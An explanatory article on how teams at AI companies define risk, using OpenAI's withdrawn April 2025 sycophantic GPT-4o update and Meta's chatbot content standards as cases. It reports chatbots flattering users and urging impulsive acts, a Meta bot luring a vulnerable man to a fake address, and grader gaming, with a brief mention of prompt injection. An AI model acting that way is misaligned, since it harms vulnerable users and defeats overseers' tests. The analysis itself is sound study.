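# How product, security, trust-and-safety and frontier-safety teams in AI companies define risk

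## What risk means and which teams in an AI company handle it

AI companies usually divide the work of judging risk among several teams, which do not all define it the same way. For example, before launching a tool that lets its Claude models operate a computer, Anthropic determined that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, as it reported in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). A trust-and-safety team would want to know how many accounts will send spam, while a security team might worry more about hidden instructions on a web page hijacking the tool. A product team would ask how many honest customers the countermeasures will annoy. A frontier-safety team, which looks for harm on the scale of mass casualties, might not count spam as a risk.

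Anthropic's response addressed more than one of these interpretations. It built new detection methods, gave itself the option of switching the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse, and added protections against such hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. Other findings are harder to resolve to every team's satisfaction, because a result that one team would treat as grounds for stopping a launch may be something another would monitor after launch.

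### Definitions of risk

Risk usually means a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this definition. It lists individuals, communities, organizations, society and the planet among those who can suffer harm, but does not rank them. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organization will bear to reach its aims. Two teams can therefore follow the same definition but consider harm to different groups and accept different amounts of risk.

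ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard *Risk management* (2018), defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives can be at any level of an organization. A product team that fears losing users to a competitor is therefore using the word correctly, even if nobody would get hurt. Safety standards define it more narrowly. ISO/IEC Guide 51, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A launch manager using ISO 31000 and a safety engineer using Guide 51 could disagree about whether delaying a launch raises or lowers risk.

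An older definition is more exact. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it would do. They objected to the common shorthand "risk is probability times consequence", because multiplying throws away the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, yet hardly anyone would handle them in the same way. For Kaplan and Garrick the risk is closer to a curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage.

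People filling in the triplets can still disagree about every column. The list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of a well-known reactor safety study raised this objection because they worried about accidents the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for all unlisted scenarios and asking what probability to assign it. Damage can also come in several kinds, such as lives and property, with no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

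Kaplan and Garrick distinguished two kinds of likelihood. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials show and "probability" for a degree of belief. A trust-and-safety team with millions of conversations to sample can work with frequencies. A frontier-safety team that asks whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon has no repeated trials to count, so any number it gives expresses a degree of belief. The two kinds of number understandably carry different weight in a meeting, but a team can measure a frequency well and still be measuring the wrong thing.

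Kaplan and Garrick also held that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox thinks it is safe to reach in, while anyone who knows about the snake does not. Teams in a company also know different things, so they may judge the same risk differently. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that a Society for Risk Analysis committee tried for four years to define "risk", then gave up and suggested that authors choose their own definitions and explain them clearly.

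*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frontier-safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, and finds that the frameworks tend to leave their definition of risk implicit. OpenAI refers explicitly to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and others seem to assume it. If the baseline includes rival models, a system can count as less risky because a competitor released something similar. The frameworks also rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, but they rarely translate those levels into likelihood and severity. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a dangerous ability is a hazard, a source of possible harm, and the size of the risk also depends on the safeguards around it.

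### The four functions

A product team builds and ships features and is responsible for whether people find them useful. In a job posting for a product manager on its core models, OpenAI asks for someone to define success through tests and live product metrics while balancing quality, usefulness, speed, safety, reliability and cost. Safety here is one of several goals the manager has to trade off. In another posting, for its experimentation platform, OpenAI lists "rollout safety" among a product manager's concerns, which presumably means that a new feature should not break the service.

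Security teams are responsible for the company's systems and what they contain. OpenAI's job posting *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes the team's task as protecting the company's technology, people and products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, lists assets including training data, customer data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). The aim is to preserve their confidentiality (outsiders cannot read them), integrity (nobody tampers with them) and availability (they work when needed).

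Trust-and-safety teams write the rules for users, look for violations and decide what to do about particular people and content. OpenAI has a group that protects products and users from abuse and fraud, according to its *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations*, and its *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes round-the-clock cover for urgent cases that need human judgment. At Anthropic, a team called Safeguards does most of this work. It designs the usage policy and considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to individual autonomy. Anthropic describes this scheme as a way of thinking about harm, without formal grades, so it does not specify how to weigh psychological harm against economic harm.

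Frontier-safety teams deal with threats "that could scale to an extreme level of severity", a phrase from OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*. The person in that job develops threat models, which are detailed accounts of how a model's misuse or its own behaviour could end in severe harm. They also forecast risks that have not yet appeared and help estimate how much risk remains after safeguards. Some companies and legislatures quantify severe harm in deaths or dollars.

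These functions overlap, most awkwardly over cyberattacks. A security team asks whether an attacker can get into the company, while a frontier-safety team asks whether the company's model could help an attacker get in somewhere else. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and an incident in which a model broke into a computer system could plausibly fall under both. Anthropic's Safeguards team describes work ranging from spam and election information to testing whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, so it handles both trust and safety and frontier safety.

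Team names are a poor guide to which risks a team handles. The 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues found that responsibility for frontier risk lay with a Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, executive officers at Microsoft, a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI and an AGI Safety Council at Google. These arrangements probably differ partly because Anthropic and OpenAI are mainly frontier AI businesses, while Microsoft and Google develop it within much larger ones.

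Team names also change. The news site TNW reported that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, the second time in less than two years that it had placed them under a research lead. Weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that separate senior staff handle biological and cyber risks. It is therefore easier for outsiders to establish what safety work a company does than which team does it.

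### The stages of a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepared ChatGPT updates at the time. The order of the steps is probably typical, though the details vary and have changed since. Some safety work starts before there is a model to test. OpenAI's job posting *Program Manager, Safety* describes a role in which one person tracks "risk tables", safeguards and decision points from early planning to a review after launch, with input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff.

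In the next stage, training, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of data and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Choosing how much weight to give each signal is a decision about risk. Product concerns influence training through user feedback, and trust-and-safety staff also contribute. Anthropic's Safeguards team works with the training teams on topics such as how Claude should respond when a user talks about self-harm. Security staff have to protect the unfinished model throughout. The protections OpenAI lists include encryption, access that needs approval from several people, and closed test environments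 with restricted outgoing connections.

The company then runs internal tests. At OpenAI these cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the company uses the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced designers also spend time talking to the model, in what staff call "vibe checks". This stage mostly covers what the product team wants to know, though a tester may notice something that no other team is measuring.

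Safety evaluation comes next. Some of its tests are blocking checks, which stop a launch if the model fails. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking checks dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confidently making things up), but used those results more to track progress than to hold back a release. If a model might be among the most capable, the frontier-safety function examines whether it could cause severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teams attack it to find weaknesses. Anthropic's Safeguards team also tests at this stage whether Claude follows the usage policy, including over long conversations.

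A model that passes the earlier checks goes to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people using the new version with people using the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The product team handles this stage, which provides the first evidence from real users. But the measures are aggregates, so serious harm to a handful of people would barely change them.

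Someone then has to approve the release. For models under its governance framework, OpenAI promises to document why the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) is acceptable, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. If the residual risk is too high, it commits to adding safeguards before deployment. The standard for smaller updates was looser in 2025. The people deciding weighed test scores, trial results and testers' impressions, and OpenAI conceded that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the established safety risks.

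After release, trust-and-safety staff take on much of the work. Anthropic runs classifiers, models that check conversations for particular violations. When a classifier flags a conversation, the company can steer Claude's response, stop it or take action against the account. The Safeguards team also estimates how common particular harms are across accounts. Product staff track usage, and security staff watch for intrusions. OpenAI expects to learn of safety incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, which is one reason a model that passed every earlier stage can still go back to the people who approved it.

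### Six questions for comparing the teams

The functions meet the same model at different stages and with different duties. Six questions bring out what each of them means by risk:

1. Whose harm counts? It may be the user's, the company's, or that of people who have never used the product. NIST points out that those who suffer harm are not always direct users.
2. What unit does the team count? Candidates include users, conversations, accounts, software flaws, intrusions and deaths.
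3. How does the team measure it? A thumbs-down rate, a reviewer's reading of a conversation and an expert's forecast are all measurements of a sort, with very different errors.
4. Where does the line lie? Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, as Ziosi and colleagues note in their 2025 comparison, whereas AI companies' thresholds are mostly descriptions in words.
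5. What happens by default when the evidence is unclear? OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. A team with the opposite default lets a launch go ahead until somebody shows a reason to stop.
6. Who decides? The people who find a problem often only advise, and the person with authority may read their finding through another team's definition.

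The fifth question probably deserves more attention than it gets, because evidence before a launch is nearly always incomplete. The default may therefore determine the outcome more often than the line does.

### Where the evidence comes from

Company frameworks are useful for showing what a company has publicly committed to, but the company may not have followed the procedures they describe, or may have rushed them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the 2025 ChatGPT update contrasts OpenAI's promise of "rigorous measurement" with its later admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy, the excessive flattery and agreement that the update produced. Job postings have a similar weakness because they describe the work a company wants from a new hire.

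Companies choose what goes into their own post-mortems, and hindsight can make a muddled decision look like a clear choice between two options. Still, a company has little to gain from inventing a failure, so its admissions are more credible than the reassurances that come with them.

Lawsuits bring out internal documents and sworn testimony that companies would not have published. In Musk v. Altman, a board member testified that an OpenAI oversight committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But the claims in a complaint are allegations, and lawyers pick the messages that help their side, often leaving out the ones that came before and after.

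Press reports can misdescribe a reorganization even when they draw on insiders. In the Preparedness dispute, TNW acknowledged that it should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing. Interview studies provide the most direct evidence of how staff argue before a decision, but few exist. The people who agree to talk may be unhappier or more cautious than their colleagues, and a small sample cannot show how common their views are.

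## Product teams: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they told it. In its post-mortem of May 2, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Test results before launch had been mostly good, and users in a trial had liked the new version. A product team would normally take that as a strong reason to release it.

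### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI built such updates from many small changes to the training process. Staff tested the changes separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated the result. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. The changes included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data.

The feedback change added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the simplest version of such training, the total reward is a weighted sum of all the signals:

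$$R(x, y) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ the model's answer, $r_i$ the score from signal $i$ and $w_i$ the weight of that signal. OpenAI has not published its own formula, but invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.3 points. A new signal that favours flattery by 0.2 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, so a test of that change alone shows little wrong. A second change that favours flattery by 0.2 looks just as harmless alone. With both in place the flattering answer wins by 0.1, and training pushes the model towards it.

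OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company was less sure about the effect of memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but had not been shown to do so generally.

It is reasonable to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people give it to answers that are right and to ones that are merely pleasant. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

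Before April, researchers had already shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting reprinted by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. The thumbs signal therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency towards agreeable answers.

### The checks before launch

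The post-mortem lists the checks that OpenAI ran on new models at the time. Only some of them could stop a launch.

| Check | What it looked for | Could it stop a launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill at mathematics, coding and chat, plus personality and general usefulness | OpenAI mentions no such rule | Generally good |
| Vibe checks | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's rules for its behaviour | No, the testers advised | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
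| Safety evaluations: misuse | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user | Yes | No failure reported |
| Safety evaluations: high-stakes topics | Answers to questions about suicide or health | Unclear | No public result |
| Safety evaluations: hallucination and deception | Invented facts and misleading answers | Mostly not, they tracked progress | No public result |
| Frontier-risk tests | Ability to cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons | Presumably, where OpenAI ran them | No public result |
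| Red teaming | Weak defences against known harms, and new risks | Presumably, where OpenAI ran it | No public result |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | No fixed rule, but decisive here | Users liked it |

OpenAI reserved frontier-risk tests for models that might be among the most capable. It reserved red teaming for those models and for risky new kinds of product. It expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so it may have done neither. None of the checks measured sycophancy.

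Unlike the blocking checks, vibe checks had no threshold for failure. Someone had to weigh the testers' unease against the other evidence, most of which was quantitative.

The A/B test was also not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then used those clicks, among other measures, to judge it, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well.

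Small trials also tend to miss rare harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people try a new version and staff read every conversation without finding a case of serious harm. The true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (the usual 95% upper bound). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so that rate would mean serious harm to about 150,000 people.

A larger trial would not have solved the problem, because people tend to like the behaviour that harms them. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery, describes an experiment with 2,405 participants that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make peace. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to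 50%. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again.

An A/B test would score all this as an improvement. It would also miss the effects on people outside the trial, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

### The decision and the rollback

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on April 24 and finished on April 25.

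Users began complaining almost immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Changing the prompt is much faster than retraining, but it usually changes a model's behaviour less.

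OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, and the process took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

OpenAI soon said that launching the update was "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) found the company's first explanation thin but welcomed the longer one that followed. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Neither explanation names the people who approved the update, and in July 2025 Georgetown Law listed how it was approved and who was accountable for the approval process among its open questions. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether anyone responsible for safety had agreed to the release.

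### What employees told The New York Times

In November 2025 *The New York Times* published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It matches the company's account of events in outline and adds a good deal about what the product team was measuring.

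Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson defended it by saying that people return to a product they find useful. Return rates had not always mattered much at the company. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the April update, recalled that hiring an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

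The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

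Both versions could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding. OpenAI admitted that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Its account has the advantage of dating from the week after the rollback, before the company faced wrongful-death lawsuits, but the company still had an interest in describing the warning as vague. The employees spoke months later, after the outcome was known. Still, three people remembered the same channel, which is fairly good evidence that somebody had identified the problem by name.

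The accounts also differ on what the rollback achieved. OpenAI told users they were back on a version "with more balanced responses". That version, known as GG and dating from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default until August.

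The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are more relevant to the versions that OpenAI left in place. They do not show HH's effects, because it was available for only a few days.

### Harm that no team could veto

The other teams missed the problem for different reasons. The update involved no intrusion, so a security team had nothing to investigate. OpenAI's investigators, who did trust-and-safety work, were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found, so they could not have known how many such conversations there were.

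Frontier-safety staff were concerned with far larger harms. Georgetown Law points out that ten days before the launch, OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from the risks its Preparedness Framework required it to assess before release. Keeping that requirement would probably not have helped, because nobody was using the April update to manipulate the public.

The safety checks that could block a launch came closest to testing for sycophancy, but they mostly covered cases in which a user wants to do harm and the model should refuse. With a sycophantic model, the user may have no bad intentions and may be the person who gets hurt. Tests on suicide and health covered some of these cases, but a model that answers a direct question about suicide well can still spend three hours assuring someone that their neighbours are spying on them.

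OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act, already prohibited sycophancy, but no launch test checked for it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but that work had not become part of the launch process either.

One of these studies could have led the product team to question how it measured success. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. But a rise in daily use that looks good on a product dashboard could still be a warning sign to a researcher.

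The Model Behavior team was the only group known to have raised the right concern before launch, and it could not block the update. OpenAI said afterwards that it had not made personal advice a primary focus because far fewer people had used ChatGPT that way a year earlier. That may explain why nobody had written a test, but it is less convincing as evidence that the company could not have foreseen the problem. In 2020, its staff had argued over Replika, a chatbot companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, after users became attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

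### The case for OpenAI's decision

The decision to launch was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Experienced testers often dislike a change of tone that turns out not to matter. If "slightly off" were enough to stop a launch, companies would release very little, and users would wait longer for real improvements. Such an objection is also harder to resolve than a failed test, which a team can run again after fixing the model, because it is unclear what would satisfy the tester and the unease may never go away.

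OpenAI also noticed the problem within about two days of completing the rollout, reduced it the same night and had largely reversed the update by Tuesday. A company that can undo a release this quickly has some justification for taking more risk with it. The same reasoning would not apply to stolen model weights, because a company cannot undo the theft.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly in large part because the model had become so silly. People posted its answers online because they were funny. GG's milder sycophancy provoked no comparable backlash and lasted for months. Restoring an old model also doesn't help someone who has already stopped taking their medication with the withdrawn model's encouragement.

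OpenAI could also have held the update for a week or two and used measurements to check the testers' hunch. The idea was not new, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, as the *Times* noted.

A later Anthropic study measured sycophancy with an automatic classifier that judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and kept its praise in proportion. The results, which Willison quotes from May 2026 in *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*, showed sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, so a team that saw only the average would have missed where the problem was worst.

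### Whether behaviour problems now block launches

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to offer an optional early trial of some updates and to describe the known limitations of even small updates.

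Measurement had improved by that August, when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave sycophancy scores for the first model to replace GPT-4o as the default. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it makes similar scores less trustworthy as a check because the model may have learned to satisfy the grader.

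In October 2025 OpenAI created tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which it then added to its pre-launch safety review. The next month it released GPT-5.1 Instant, which did slightly worse than its predecessor on both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) also reports that live A/B tests suggested the model was slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance. The company warned that the error bars were wide because bad answers were rare and the trials were small.

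The clearest evidence from 2026 is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March. The new model did worse than its predecessor in tests for self-harm and forbidden sexual content, and OpenAI released it anyway. On self-harm, the company said that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. On sexual content, it pointed to other safeguards in ChatGPT. The card gives no sycophancy score.

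This is hard to reconcile with the promise made in 2025. A test had found a decline, but live user data looked fine and the launch went ahead. The live data presumably had the weakness OpenAI had described four months earlier.

The lower score has a reasonable defence. OpenAI built these tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so a lower score does not mean that ordinary users will see many bad answers. A blocking check also sets a minimum score, and a model can get slightly worse and still meet it. But the card does not include the minimum, so readers cannot tell whether the model met one or OpenAI never set one.

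User engagement remained an important measure for the product team. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the one-click feedback behind the April failure. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. He may be right, since OpenAI was at least measuring sycophancy by then.

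OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left the model available to outside developers. It had tried to withdraw it in August 2025 but restored it after some paying customers objected, according to its announcement of the final date, February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). Publicly, the company cited declining use, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. To Vima reports that, according to people briefed on the decision, officials also said in internal meetings that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. By then, the newspaper reports, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves or suffered other serious harm.

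By September 2026 OpenAI was using the word "blocking" for a different kind of behaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, uses the word for an alignment evaluation, done before employees may use the model, that checks whether the model itself might act harmfully. The overview does not mention sycophancy. None of these documents describes a launch that OpenAI stopped because a model was too agreeable, although a company has little reason to announce versions it decides not to release.

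## Content rules: Meta's standards for what its chatbots may say

OpenAI had no launch test for the behaviour that went wrong in its April 2025 update. Meta did have detailed written rules for its chatbots, but some of them permitted the behaviour that later caused a scandal. On August 14, 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a report that Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The document, which was more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

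### What the standards permitted

The passage that drew the most attention allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example accepted affectionate praise of an eight-year-old's body. The standards did prohibit more explicit content. According to the wording quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, a chatbot could not describe sexual acts to a child during roleplay. It also could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and that age cutoff suggests a looser rule for teenagers.

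Other parts of the document drew similar lines:

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation, praise of a child's looks | Describing sexual acts in roleplay, or a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race and other protected characteristics | Demeaning statements, such as an argument that one race is less intelligent | Hate speech outside this exception |
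| False claims | An invented story about a living person's health, if labelled untrue | The same story without the label |
| Professional advice | Less definite answers | Definitive legal, medical or financial advice, with phrases such as "I recommend" |
| Violent images | Adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

Meta noted in the document that the outputs it called "acceptable" were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The standards were therefore a minimum, which people who train a model need in order to know which answers to reject. "Acceptable" means only that the company can tolerate an answer, so a reviewer who approves the minimum has not agreed that a chatbot ought to behave that way.

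Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled by some of what Meta allowed. She distinguished between a company letting users post troubling material and producing it itself. A social network that removes too much silences the people who posted it. Stopping a chatbot from writing a racist paragraph doesn't take down anyone's speech, although it does refuse a user's request. Meta may have carried over habits from moderating posts, where leaving offensive material up is often the cautious choice.

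### Risk judged one reply at a time

With rulebooks of this kind, a rater usually reads a user's prompt and the chatbot's reply, finds the relevant rule and marks the reply acceptable or unacceptable. The company can use those marks to train or test the model. Raters can reach the same verdict independently, and the company can correct a bad rule by deleting it.

Meta's standards have "risk" in their title but leave out most of what Kaplan and Garrick meant by the word. Each rule describes a scenario and gives a verdict, with no estimate of how likely harm is and only two grades of severity. Many of the verdicts also depend on features a rater can see in the text, such as a disclaimer or a particular phrase, which may have little to do with whether anyone gets hurt. For example, someone who reads false medical information may act on it even if the chatbot never wrote "I recommend".

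A second Reuters story, published the same day, illustrates the problem. *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) explains that it concerned a man with a cognitive impairment who died while trying to reach a Meta chatbot he believed was real. The chatbot, "Big sis Billie", had flirted with him and encouraged him to visit a fake address in New York, and he died from a fall on the way, according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*. A rater who saw a single message would have had little reason to object to flirting with an adult, and might not have known that the address was fake or that the man was likely to go there.

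A flat ban on chatbots posing as real people or inviting users to meet them might still have prevented his death, and it would be easy to apply to single replies. It is harder to write such a rule for dependence, or for the kind of steady flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its update. Telling a lonely person that the chatbot missed them is probably harmless once but may not be every night for a year, and a rater judging single replies would give the message the same mark each time.

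The man was also an adult, so rules for minors would not have protected him. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's Codex Center argued that anyone who is lonely could be vulnerable to a companion with no needs of its own. He worried that policymakers would concentrate on age limits and leave adults with little protection. A content rule can account for a user's age because the company often has it on file, but the company has no comparable record of whether a user is lonely.

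Meta knew how to measure cumulative effects. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which ended a case about child safety on Meta's platforms, includes figures from an internal presentation of August 2022. The presentation found that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it late at night when most people would be asleep. These figures came from following people for a week, whereas the content standards applied to individual replies.

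Another weakness of counting violations came up in the same case. Meta publishes reports on the prevalence of material that breaks its rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that these reports assess the company's ability to detect problems, not how common they are. He was talking about social media, but the objection is stronger for a chatbot whose rules permit the harmful reply, because Meta could have applied its standards perfectly and found no violations while its chatbots flirted with children.

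### How the rules passed review

Meta has not explained what it asked each reviewer to check. One plausible explanation for the approvals is that each function considered only its own question, so all of them could have approved the document in good faith without anyone deciding whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. Lawyers would have looked for legal liability. Douek thought the law on such material was unsettled, so they may have found no clear prohibition. Policy staff could have checked that the rules were consistent with one another and with the company's position on free expression. Engineers needed rules that many raters would apply in the same way, and an example with a stated age and sample wording is easy to apply, even if what it allows is bad.

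This explanation fits the chief ethicist less well, since that decision was presumably part of the job. The document's length may be part of the reason, because senior people often approve long rulebooks without reading every example.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples and notes "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said already prohibited content that sexualizes children and sexualized roleplay between adults and minors. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Even when a general policy is sound, raters are likely to follow bad examples that contradict it, because the examples show how to decide the case in front of them.

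A mistake also doesn't explain why the passages stayed in the rules for so long. In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages and included sexualized underage characters. That gave Meta good reason to reread its rules, but it removed the passages only after Reuters sent questions in August. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters raised, and the company declined to share the updated document.

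### The argument inside Meta

Messages that became public in January 2026 show that some staff raised the broader question at least 19 months before the Reuters report. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters article carried by DZRH News, describes the messages, which New Mexico's attorney general obtained for his lawsuit. The messages concern companion chatbots that Meta released in early 2024 and do not show who drafted or approved the content standards.

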